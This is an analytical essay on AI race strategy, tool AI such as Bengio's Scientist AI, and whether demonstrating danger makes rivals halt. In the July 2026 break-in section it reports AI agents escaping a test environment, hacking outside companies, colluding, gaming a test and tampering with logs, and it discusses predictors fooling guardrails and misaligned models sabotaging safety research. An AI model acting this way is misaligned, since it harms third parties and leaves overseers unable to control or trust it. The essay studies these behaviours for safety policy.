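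According to the same page, agency also emerges without developers intending it, because training a system to succeed at hard tasks tends to make it more driven. The page's example is OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to repair a faulty test. The swarm of OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 is a more serious case.

Gwern's economic prediction has therefore held up well. A company can take away a model's tools, as OpenAI said it would for its most capable models in September 2026, but doing so for long means giving up a product that people pay for. The evidence on learning is more mixed, since the models gained much of their knowledge by predicting fixed data and were trained by reward only afterwards.

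### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has founded the nonprofit LawZero to build Scientist AI, a general system without agency. The design is based on the premise that intelligence will keep growing. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, describes the aim as limiting affordances and goal-directedness while pursuing intelligence.

The 2025 design has two parts. A world model generates theories that might explain the available data, and an inference machine uses them to answer questions. Given a question X and a possible answer Y, the machine estimates the probability of Y by averaging over theories T:

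P(Y | X, data) = Σ P(T | data) × P(Y | X, T)

A theory gets more weight if it predicted the data well and is short. Each additional bit needed to state it halves its initial weight. If two theories explain the evidence equally well, and one gives a drug a 40 percent chance of causing liver damage while the other gives it none, the machine should report 20 percent. Ordinary training might produce a model that settles on either theory and makes confident predictions from it.

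Bengio and colleagues expect the preference for short theories to discourage hidden goals as well. Ten extra bits of "agentic instructions" would cut a theory's initial weight by a factor of 1,024, and elaborate scheming would take many more bits than that. They also want the system to keep no memory between questions. If an answer might bring about what it predicts, as a published election forecast could, the user can ask about an imaginary world in which nobody reads the answer.

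The design treats text differently from how a language model does. If someone has written that a drug is safe, the system records only that this person made the claim. It treats the truth of the claim as a separate unknown with its own probability, because the writer might have been mistaken or paid. In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argued that such a system may withhold knowledge but will not lie.

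Scientist AI also answers part of Gwern's argument about learning. A separate component can propose experiments in proportion to how much they would reduce uncertainty about the competing theories, and people decide whether to run them. It could suggest the ten doses in the toxicity example without controlling a laboratory. Waiting for people to decide would be a disadvantage mainly in fields where experiments take seconds.

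### The 2026 safety argument

The 2025 paper offers only this informal reasoning, without equations. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical argument for the central component, called the Predictor. Its training must be "consequence-invariant", meaning that the training never rewards a version of the Predictor for what happens after people use its answers. For example, it would not reward the Predictor for how patients react to being told they are doomed.

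A guardrail then checks each answer before release. It compares the odds of a specified harm with and without the answer, and blocks the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set threshold. Suppose the chance of harm is 2 percent with the answer and 1 percent without it. The log-odds rise by ln(0.02/0.98) − ln(0.01/0.99), or about 0.7, so the guardrail would block the answer at a threshold of 0.5.

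The same Predictor estimates the harm, so a dishonest one could approve its own dangerous answers. The main theorem is that, under certain assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a Predictor that gets past the guardrail and causes serious harm, because it would have to underestimate the harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Few possible Predictors do this, and training never selects for it.

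This depends heavily on any coordination between errors being accidental. Suppose a disaster requires misleading answers to 20 questions, and each answer has a one in ten chance of misleading in the required direction. If the errors are independent, the chance of all 20 is 10⁻²⁰. If a single habit of playing down danger causes all of them, the chance could be close to one in ten. People do play down danger, and a system that learns from their writing could pick up the habit. Separating claims from facts is supposed to prevent this, but Bengio and colleagues have so far specified only what that step must achieve, not an algorithm for it.

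They also exclude honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, and misuse by people. An honest Predictor can be badly wrong about a danger if the data contain little evidence of it.

The system is at an early stage. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced a donation from Nvidia of computing resources that it needs to train and evaluate core components at scale. The 2025 paper acknowledged that researchers had tried the underlying methods only on theories in particular domains, with networks much smaller than frontier models. A leader that is only months ahead probably can't wait for the full design. Bengio and colleagues suggest adapting an existing language model as a guardrail in the meantime, but that model would keep the habits it learned from imitating people.

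### Aguirre's limits

LawZero offers companies a safer system to build. The physicist Anthony Aguirre wants governments to forbid AI that combines high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, as well as the superintelligence that might follow. He makes this proposal in *Keep the Future Human*, an essay he first posted in 2023 and revised in March 2025.

The combination matters because most useful systems lack at least one of the three. A program that predicts how proteins fold can be far better at it than any person, but it is narrow and runs only when instructed. A self-driving car acts on its own, but only in one domain. A chatbot with no access to other software is broad and can be fairly intelligent, but it has little autonomy. A company that withheld general agents could still sell all of these.

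Aguirre's list resembles the three pillars, with autonomy covering both actions and goals and intelligence split into depth and breadth, but the two proposals would allow different systems. Keep the Future Human calls for hard global limits on AI's general capability, set at roughly human level, which could be raised after strong safety guarantees and a worldwide discussion. A superhuman Scientist AI would have little autonomy, but its general capability would seem to exceed that limit. Bengio's proposal relies on a system without goals being safe at any level of intelligence. Aguirre's limit would still offer some protection if a system thought to have no goals turned out to have them.

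The limits would require international cooperation, though Aguirre thinks less would be needed than one might expect. A leader can follow them alone, but only while it is willing to lose ground to rivals that don't.

### What narrow systems could do for a halt

A leader that wants a halt could use narrow tools to help verify it. Suppose inspectors are responsible for 1,000 data centres, one of which is secretly training a forbidden model. A narrow system that analyses power use and network traffic has a 99 percent chance of flagging that site and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. The inspectors would then have about eleven sites to visit instead of a thousand. A false alarm would lead only to an unnecessary visit, and a person could review each case quickly. The system would need regular updates to keep up with attempts to evade it.

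Forecasting is the most natural use for a predictor like LawZero's. In the earlier example of a trade between two countries, the leader's choice between racing and a deal depended on how risky it thought racing was. A trustworthy estimate of that risk could settle the choice. But the rival would have to trust the estimate too, and it would have little reason to accept a forecast from its opponent's system unless its own experts could examine the data and training.

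Tools are also fairly well suited to protecting against pathogens. Narrow models could help scientists design vaccines or recognise dangerous sequences in orders for synthetic DNA. Trials and manufacturing take much longer than a person's decision to proceed, so keeping people in charge would add little delay. But the same knowledge can help someone design a weapon. Bengio and colleagues list biological weapons among the possible misuses of Scientist AI, and a model limited to biology could be misused in the same way.

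Tools are weakest in cyber defence. A system that finds flaws in software and drafts repairs is useful before an attack, but during one, an attacker's agents can act in seconds while the defender's engineers are still reading the first recommendation. *AI Safety* (2026) illustrates one compromise, in which an agent proposes a software patch and a non-agentic predictor estimates the consequences before the patch goes out. This removes the delay, but the defender is then using an agent supervised by a tool.

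### What they cannot do

None of these systems stops a rival from building a general agent. A detector can help inspectors decide where to look, but someone with the authority to close the site has to do so. Wei Dai's pivotal tool, by contrast, would itself stop the rival. Bengio and colleagues concede that humanity might need a safe superintelligent agent to defend itself against a rogue one, and they hope Scientist AI could help researchers find out whether a safe one is possible.

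A tool's design also can't stop its users from turning it into an agent. Bengio and colleagues describe a user who asks the tool what an agent would do to achieve some goal, has ordinary software carry out the answer, feeds the result back in and asks again. The loop supplies the memory, goals and actions that the designers left out. Setting it up doesn't take much effort. Within weeks of OpenAI opening GPT-3 to outside developers in June 2020, someone had connected it to a command line and tried to make it run by itself.

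The developer can block this while it controls access, by having a guardrail refuse dangerous questions and watching for users who run such loops. But someone who steals the model's weights can leave the guardrail out, so a leader that builds a very strong predictor needs security about as good as it would need for an agent. Even without theft, honest customers could use the predictor to speed up their own AI research, including research on agents.

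The leader's position also gets worse with time. Forgoing agents slows it down, and once its lead is gone, someone else has the most capable agents. According to Bengio and colleagues, a guardrail has to be at least as capable as the system it guards. A leader that has fallen behind could therefore no longer rely on its own predictor to judge what those agents were doing.

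## Demonstrating the danger so that others stop

A leader that cannot force its rivals to stop can still try to persuade them. It has the most capable systems, so it will usually see dangerous behaviour first. It can use its lead to study that behaviour and publish the results, hoping that rivals will stop once they understand the danger or that governments will make them. If every company had already agreed to the coordinated pausing that Alaga and Schuett proposed, such a warning would start a pause; otherwise, the leader has only its evidence to rely on.

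Compared with the other uses of a lead, the leader gives up little by publishing evidence, because it can keep developing while its researchers run the tests. If nobody responds, it is still ahead. Critch relied on this kind of persuasion when he argued against pivotal acts.

### What a sceptic would have to accept

Suppose a company announces that one of its models tried to copy itself onto outside computers. The head of a rival company could believe the announcement was honest and still see no reason to stop.

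| The sceptic's doubt | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|
| The behaviour isn't real, because the test invited it or the researchers misread the records | Full records, examined by people who don't depend on the company |
| It isn't general, because it happened to one odd model in one odd setting | The same behaviour in several models and in ordinary use |
| It is easy to remove, and the next round of training will fix it | Serious attempts to remove it that fail, or that only teach the model to hide it |
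| The sceptic's own models wouldn't do it | The same tests on those models, run by evaluators the sceptic trusts |

These doubts compound. A sceptic might think there is a 70 percent chance that the behaviour is real, and give each of the three further steps the same chance if the earlier ones hold. The chance that the behaviour is a problem for the sceptic's own company is then 0.7^4, or about 24 percent. The last step is the hardest for the leader to establish because the leader can't test its rivals' unreleased models. It can publish its tests for rivals to run, but a rival can keep a worrying result to itself.

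The leader may also have only a short time to collect convincing evidence. A weak model that misbehaves is easy to catch but easy to dismiss as harmless. A much stronger model would be more alarming, but it might be able to hide its misbehavior. Good precautions also make persuasion harder, because an escape attempt that a company stops frightens people less than an escape that does damage.

### What a demonstration gives away

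A demonstration also shows rivals that a powerful system can be built, and they may be able to guess roughly how much compute it took. Stalin launched his crash programme to build an atomic bomb in the same month that the United States bombed Hiroshima. His spies had already reported on the American project, but the bombing proved that the weapon worked.

Something similar may have happened on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos, a model it had not yet released, had learned to find and exploit unknown security flaws. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, some of the flaws had gone unnoticed in common software for almost twenty years. By announcing this, Anthropic warned governments and software companies, but it also let every other developer know that a model could now do it.

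A leader can limit what a demonstration reveals by describing what a model did without explaining how it acquired the ability, or by giving the details only to governments and auditors. Everyone else then has to take the evidence on trust. Evidence that a model disobeys its developers reveals less than evidence of new abilities, but the most frightening incidents show both. For example, an AI agent that breaks into a company's systems without permission shows that it is able to do so as well as that it disobeys.

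### Whether proof would make developers stop

Buck Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use untrustworthy AI safely. In Redwood's *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option*, he argues that companies with strong evidence that their models are trying to escape won't necessarily stop deploying them. They might have a defensible reason, such as needing the models to reduce a greater danger from other companies' AI, or they might carry on without one. Redwood's earlier post, *Catching AIs red-handed*, is a little more hopeful, treating shutdown as the simplest and most obvious response and considering it plausible that developers will adopt it as a policy.

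The payoffs of the race give another reason for doubt. In the earlier example of two countries racing, the race was worth 84(1 − c) to the leader, where c is the chance that it ends in catastrophe. If the leader stops alone, the follower still builds the dangerous system, so the risk remains c. The leader then gets the loser's payoff of 20(1 − c), which is lower than 84(1 − c) for any c below 1. So in this example, no amount of evidence would make it worthwhile for the leader to stop alone.

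However, evidence could make the leader prefer a deal by raising its estimate of c above about 32 percent. Starting from 5 percent, the leader would need evidence about nine times as likely to appear if racing leads to catastrophe as if it doesn't, which is strong but not impossibly strong.

The example assumes that the follower's system would be as dangerous as the leader's. A company that thinks its own system is unusually dangerous has a better reason to stop alone. Otherwise, a demonstration is more useful as a way to win support for an agreement or a law than as a substitute for one.

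### The break-ins of July 2026

The year 2026 is the best test so far of whether demonstrating the danger makes others stop, because developers and governments had more evidence of dangerous AI behaviour than in any earlier year. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped a closed environment and broken into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, apparently to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test.

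This was not a deliberate demonstration. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing, and had already told law enforcement. OpenAI would therefore have found it hard to keep the intrusion quiet, so we can learn more from the case about how people respond to evidence than about whether a leader will volunteer it. Anthropic's announcement in April was closer to the kind of demonstration proposed.

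For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the ladder of plans, worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) describes about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately but used an unauthorised message board. Within four hours they found a way to cheat on the test. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with logs.

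The inquiry left little doubt that the behaviour was real, but it is harder to judge whether it was general. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that the test "prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation". A sceptic could therefore attribute the attacks to the agents' instructions, although nobody had told them to attack outside companies or to organise without their developers' knowledge. At least one agent refused to take part because it judged the attack malicious, so the behaviour was not universal.

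Later events suggest that it was hard to remove. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that in September another OpenAI model got around its safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. OpenAI has also acknowledged that its agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. METR's inquiry covered only OpenAI's agents, though, so other developers could not learn much about their own agents from it alone.

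According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future inquiries to go further and find out whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour, and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. Such inquiries could take weeks or months and would require deep access to the company.

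METR stated that, apart from the exceptions noted in its report, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions. Even so, a commenter on the LessWrong forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* accused OpenAI of imposing extremely restrictive terms and then taking full credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have access like that of the US agency that investigates transport accidents, by law if necessary. This standard seems reasonable because a demonstration most needs to convince the people least inclined to trust the company.

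Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the incident was a major warning shot and "might be the last one we get". If later agents are better at avoiding detection, developers and governments may have to base their decisions on roughly the evidence they have now.

### What people did in response

| Date in 2026 | Response | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
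| 23 July | Two members of Congress introduce the AI Kill Switch Act | Nothing unless it becomes law |
| 28 July | More than 1,200 AI company employees publish the "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Nothing; it is a request to the US government |
| 12–13 September | Amodei calls for slower development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agree | Voluntary action by companies |
| 25 September | The US and China announce a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue | Talks |
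| 29 September | President Trump and six technology executives sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary audits |
| 19 November | Trump and Xi Jinping meet in Shenzhen | More talks |
| 30 November | The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI publish new proposals for limits | Nothing unless governments or companies adopt them |

None of this is a binding halt. It also isn't safe to assume that the break-ins caused everything that followed them.

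The letter came a week after OpenAI's disclosure. Its signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, but did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Nolan thinks the break-in caused widespread alarm inside and outside the companies, which probably brought in signatures. But getting employees of rival companies to agree on a text would normally take longer than a week, and Anthropic had already called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism on 4 June. The letter was also mainly about AI systems building their successors, not about hacking. David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the nonprofit Evitable, guessed that many signers felt a general unease with many causes.

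Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced their bill two days after the disclosure. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful AI systems, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The bill is the closest link between the evidence and a possible binding halt. But it might not apply to a repeat of the July break-ins, which began in a test and involved an unreleased model. It covers systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing. The bill was still in committee in late November.

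Altman and Amodei have both spoken directly about what influenced their companies' behaviour. Altman said the breach was the first he had experienced "viscerally" and that it had forced OpenAI to pause training. Amodei gave the same attack as one of his two reasons for pacing. But Lotz reports that Amodei said no incident had prompted Anthropic's delay in November.

The strongest action by the US government came before the July disclosure. According to Axios, Anthropic's April announcement pushed the Trump administration to become the industry's gatekeeper. Anthropic later had to suspend two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials decided it had similar capabilities. So evidence can persuade even a government that dislikes regulation to act. But these measures restricted who could use the models, and the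 companies could still build better ones.

The Accord is weaker. WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, an Associated Press report from December, describes it as largely a set of voluntary measures, such as safety assessments by internal and external auditors. The executives had been publicly debating the pace of AI for weeks by then, so the break-ins may well have contributed. But Trump has encouraged "self-policing" and resisted anything that might hold the industry back, and he could sign the Accord without changing either position.

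### The channel between the US and China

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported the September agreement. The incident channel is relevant to the break-ins because a hotline could help one government assure the other that an attack by AI agents was not deliberate. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asked how either government would give that assurance if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure.

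Still, American and Chinese officials had been discussing AI risks since their Geneva meeting in 2024. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests instead that Trump is willing to talk because he feels confident the US is ahead. If Chan is right, the lead made the talks easier, regardless of what anyone had learned about the danger.

In November, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders agreed at the Shenzhen summit that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The leaders also promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi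 embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

At the same gathering, Trump opposed global rules for AI. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) contrasts his position with Xi's call to coordinate on safety. Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ* reports that Trump acknowledged AI has some bad elements that need careful handling, but vowed not to allow anything that could control or restrain the technology. The person best placed to order an American halt accepted that there was some danger and still refused to slow down, seven months after the Mythos announcement and four months after the break-ins.

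### Voters and the next Congress

The evidence may still have an effect through elections. In November, Democrats won both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. The poll doesn't separate fear of uncontrolled AI from other concerns, such as the effect of data centres on electricity bills. In an AP-NORC poll in September, 64 percent of Americans thought AI had been developing too fast, but a single poll can't show how many of them thought so before July.

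The outgoing Congress declined to restrict AI, and Democrats plan to introduce many AI bills starting in January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). Democrats have not agreed on what a final law should contain. Sanders's bill would permanently ban superintelligence, while most of the leading proposals concern safety standards, testing and incident reporting.

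Trump could veto any of these bills. Overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 259 representatives, so they would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 30 in the House. Some Republicans have already joined proposals to slow AI down. Phil Aroneanu, who runs a new campaign to halt frontier development modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, expects resistance to end suddenly once it starts to weaken. That is possible, and a few months is a short time to judge how a legislature responds, but it is a large part of most companies' leads.

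### Whose interests the warnings serve

Critics say AI companies publicise the dangers of their own products because doing so is profitable. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) raised the possibility of a "strategic retreat" within days of Amodei's September essay. The finances make this plausible. According to *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026), in the Hungarian business daily Világgazdaság, Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, and only 27 percent of that went on serving paying customers. The rest went on training, research, free users and other things, so slower development could make the company more profitable. The same article reports that OpenAI may burn through $45 billion this year.

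The companies could also gain from the rules they propose if smaller competitors find them harder to meet. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) notes that Amodei's November essay appeared shortly after Anthropic's share offering, which raised $81.3 billion. The timing proves little. A company would have announced a delay before selling the shares if it expected investors to welcome the news, and afterwards if it feared their reaction.

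There is evidence that the warnings also hurt the companies. Hornstein's *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* reports that the promises to slow down unsettled some customers while both companies were preparing to sell shares. The break-ins also embarrassed OpenAI, and a company would hardly choose that kind of publicity. People with no obvious financial stake share the worry. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, compares trying to build superintelligence to Russian roulette. Although Mowshowitz is one of Anthropic's sharper critics, he endorsed the employees' text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and said it made him more hopeful about survival.

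The charge is more convincing when applied to the remedies the companies prefer. They ask for limits that would also bind their competitors, and their employees' letter left everyone free to continue in the meantime. That fits self-interest, but a sincere company would do the same if it believed that stopping alone would achieve nothing.

If a Chinese official suspects that American companies would issue the same warnings whether or not the danger was real, the warnings give that official no reason to change course, even if the suspicion is wrong. This is especially true when the same companies ask for tighter export controls. Test records that Chinese experts could examine, or tests they could repeat on Chinese models, would be much harder to dismiss.

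## The case against spending a lead on a halt

Many people who accept that advanced AI could be catastrophic still would not use a lead to stop it. Some would use the time to work on alignment instead. Others think that trying to get far ahead is dangerous, whatever the leader plans to do afterwards. Others think that delay would do more harm than good.

### Clymer's plan

The AI safety researcher Josh Clymer made a case for spending the lead on alignment in *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (2025), an informal plan for a fictional developer called Magma. The plan covers what Magma should do until one of three things happens:

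- AI systems take over the safety research from Magma's human researchers.
- Developers begin a coordinated pause of more than about four months.
- Magma lets its competitors overtake it, much as in Greenblatt and Larsen's "self immolation".

A halt is therefore one way the plan can end, but Magma begins by scaling up its systems aggressively until they considerably speed up its own research. Meanwhile, its safety staff mostly prepare for that point by raising awareness of the danger, getting ready to use AI for safety research, and working on security strong enough to keep the models from being stolen.

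The argument for scaling up first, as in Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap, is that delay is worth more late than early. A developer that slows down too soon also falls behind, so when the dangerous period begins, it has weaker AI to help its researchers, less evidence to show governments, and less influence over its rivals.

This argument for speed no longer applies once AI does much of the research. Clymer was writing in early 2025. According to Amodei, by the summer of 2026 AI systems were doing a growing share of the work of building their successors, so a company following the plan might already be close to the point where it should change course.

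### How much AI help is worth

Suppose a leader can halt for three months. If it halts early and its staff work unaided, it gets three months of safety research. If it waits until AI can do nine-tenths of the work ten times faster, and people do the remaining tenth at their usual speed, research goes about 5.3 times as fast (1/(0.1 + 0.9/10)), and a three-month halt produces about 16 months' worth of unaided research.

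Some evidence suggests that AI can help this much. Fist and Khan describe a project in which Anthropic's models proposed and tested hypotheses about an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97 percent in five to seven days, while two human researchers with a similar amount of time managed 23 percent. But two people are a very small comparison group, and success on this problem could be measured. Fist and Khan acknowledge that progress on tasks with checkable answers may not carry over to messier ones. Whether a much more capable system will remain aligned is one of the messier questions.

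The usual reply is that the argument assumes people can already trust the AI systems. If researchers don't trust the AI with half the work and have to do it themselves, research goes only about 1.8 times as fast, and they do five and a half months' worth of work in three. That is still a gain, but a misaligned system might also withhold its best ideas, or propose a safety method with a flaw that nobody notices. Fist and Khan warn that models with unintended goals could undermine the safeguards on the models they help to build.

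Supporters can answer that getting help from AI requires less trust than putting it in charge. Researchers can test a proposed method on weaker models, compare the work of separate systems, and make the final decisions themselves. This is a good answer for research that people can check, but a weaker one for the final stage, when people hand over because they can no longer keep up.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) disputes a further argument for putting alignment first. The argument is that people can use an aligned superintelligence to solve their other problems, so alignment is the only problem they need to work on now. But a leader that is only months ahead can't postpone the problem of careless followers.

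People who favour spending the lead on alignment would have reason to accept a halt if they concluded that AI can't do trustworthy safety research before it becomes dangerous, or that 16 months of such research isn't nearly enough. Clymer's plan already allows for a long coordinated pause, so good evidence that rivals would join one would also strengthen the case for seeking it early.

### The Manhattan Trap

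Clymer wants a careful developer to be in the lead. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a country should not race to superintelligence at all. They are responding to proposals like a US congressional commission's 2024 call for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. They don't object to a general American lead in technology, which they think the US can pursue without racing to superintelligence.

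Katzke and Futerman begin with two beliefs that motivate such a race. One is that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers. The other is that governments understand this and act rationally to protect their own survival. They don't defend either belief, but argue that anyone who holds both should expect racing to bring three dangers.

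**Conflict.** As the proponents of MAIM also argue, a rival has a strong reason to attack such a project before it succeeds, particularly if it expects to lose its nuclear deterrent. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the US to race without a serious risk of war:

- China might not understand what superintelligence would mean, but then the US would have nobody to race against.
- The US might hide the project, which would be very difficult because of the data centres, energy and staff involved.
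- China might think it could still win, but that would require a close race in which the US had no time to spare for safety.

Better security doesn't solve the problem. If spies can steal the research, China keeps up. If they can't, it has more reason to attack.

**Loss of control.** A system able to defeat any army would be extremely dangerous if it escaped its developers' control. Katzke and Futerman also think a decisive advantage would require capability to rise very rapidly, because otherwise rivals would have time to catch up or intervene. Rapid progress makes control harder, since methods that work on one system may fail on a much stronger one built soon afterwards. Competition also takes researchers and computing power away from safety.

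**Concentrated power.** Even if the system obeyed, the few people in command of it would have the same advantage over their own country as over others, which would make a coup much easier. Winning a race meant to protect democracy from China might therefore end democracy in the US.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that governments can't count AI capability as they count planes or missiles, so each side might enter a war expecting to win. Rendall et al. don't think China is yet bent on racing to superintelligence, so an American sprint to win the race might provoke China into joining it.

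Critch's objection to pivotal acts applies here too, even if the leader sincerely plans to stop at the last moment. Rival governments can see the leader's data centres but can't see what it intends, and they have armies they could use to act on their suspicions.

### Whether both sides would hold back

People who favour racing often see it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think it is a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if the other does too. They illustrate it with these payoffs to one country:

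| | The other country holds back | The other country races |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 10 | 0 |
| It races | 2 | 1 |

If a country thinks the other will hold back with probability q, holding back is worth 10q to it and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. Holding back is better whenever q is above one in nine, or about 11 percent. This is why Katzke and Futerman think verification could be good enough even if it is far from perfect.

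That low threshold depends on how little a country gains by racing alone. If racing alone were worth 8 instead of 2, the country would need to be more than 33 percent confident that the other side would hold back. At any value above 10, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. A government that is confident of controlling its own superintelligence, and doesn't fear attack, might well put the value that high. Katzke and Futerman's argument therefore persuades only governments that think winning the race would endanger them.

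They also describe a case in which a government would race despite the danger. Suppose the US is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the US holds back, and it considers that outcome just as bad as losing control. A government that puts its own survival first will build the system. To change that decision, an agreement would have to bring the risk of China building superintelligence below 10 percent.

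The weakest part of Katzke and Futerman's paper is its expectation that inspectors could easily tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI. AI companies now use the models they sell, or later versions of them, for their own research. Inspectors could count large data centres but would struggle to tell which work inside them led towards superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman do accept that control would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or do it with much less compute.

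They already favour a halt that both sides agree to. They could support building a lead first and using it to halt later only if they believed that rivals would let the leader pull far ahead without attacking it or racing harder. But the US already has a lead and could offer to give it up without trying to extend it. Their argument is therefore a stronger objection to Amodei's wish for the largest possible lead than to Lifland's proposal to pause now and negotiate.

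### Bostrom's model of delay

Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that neither building superintelligence nor waiting is safe. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. An aligned superintelligence might cure diseases and reverse ageing. About 170,000 people die every day, so about 31 million would die during a six-month halt, though even superintelligence could not have saved all of them.

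In his simplest model, people alive today have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence goes well, their risk of dying falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old, and their life expectancy rises to 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. Let x be the chance that it goes badly. Launching immediately then increases life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97 percent. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would be 33 percent.

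This compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom next asks how long it is worth waiting while safety research reduces the risk. Each year of waiting exposes a person to about a 2.5 percent chance of dying from other causes. Waiting makes sense for as long as the year's safety progress is worth more than that. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* include these results:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
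|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Each yearly fall is a share of the remaining risk, so a 10 percent fall would take a risk of 50 percent to 45 percent. The longest delays come when safety research moves at a moderate pace, because very fast research soon reduces the risk and very slow research makes waiting achieve little. With a 10 percent fall each year, the best moment to launch is when the risk has dropped to about 19 percent. That is close to the risk of Russian roulette with a six-chamber revolver, but Bostrom rejects the comparison because a healthy person gains nothing by playing.

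A later version of the model lets the rate of safety progress change. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" when AGI first exists, because researchers can then study the real system and use its help. In one scenario, risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 0.3 years, at 25 percent for the next year, and more slowly after that. A risk of 20 percent would fall to about 14 percent in under four months and to about 10.5 percent after 1.3 years, when launching becomes optimal in the model. Bostrom's advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", means that developers should reach AGI quickly and then may need to slow down before deploying it.

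A lead of under four months, about what the best US companies have over each other, would cover the most productive part of that pause. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a front-runner to use up its lead on such a pause, because the pause needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. He sees more ways for a government or international ban to go wrong. It might come too early and make people less willing to pause later. It might also exempt military projects or move development to less cooperative countries.

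But the model also supports hurrying before AGI exists. In a scenario where AGI is five years away and the starting risk is 20 percent, the best launch date is 3.7 years earlier than it would be without acceleration or a pause. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström describes the paper as a case for accelerationism, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. The label fits Bostrom's advice to hurry better than his advice to pause once AGI exists.

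### Whose lives count

Bostrom counts only people who are alive now, and he says that no particular policy follows from his analysis alone. Ordinary deaths are terrible but don't threaten the species, so someone who mainly wants humanity to survive would instead measure the harm of waiting by the chance that something other than AI destroys humanity in the meantime.

Suppose the background risk to humanity's survival is 0.1 percent a year, an invented figure. Someone who cares only about humanity's survival should launch when AI risk has fallen to b/(b + r), where b is the yearly background risk and r is the continuous rate at which AI risk falls. If AI risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth of its current level each year, the best delay is about 29 years. Bostrom's simpler timing model gives eight months for the same AI risk and safety progress.

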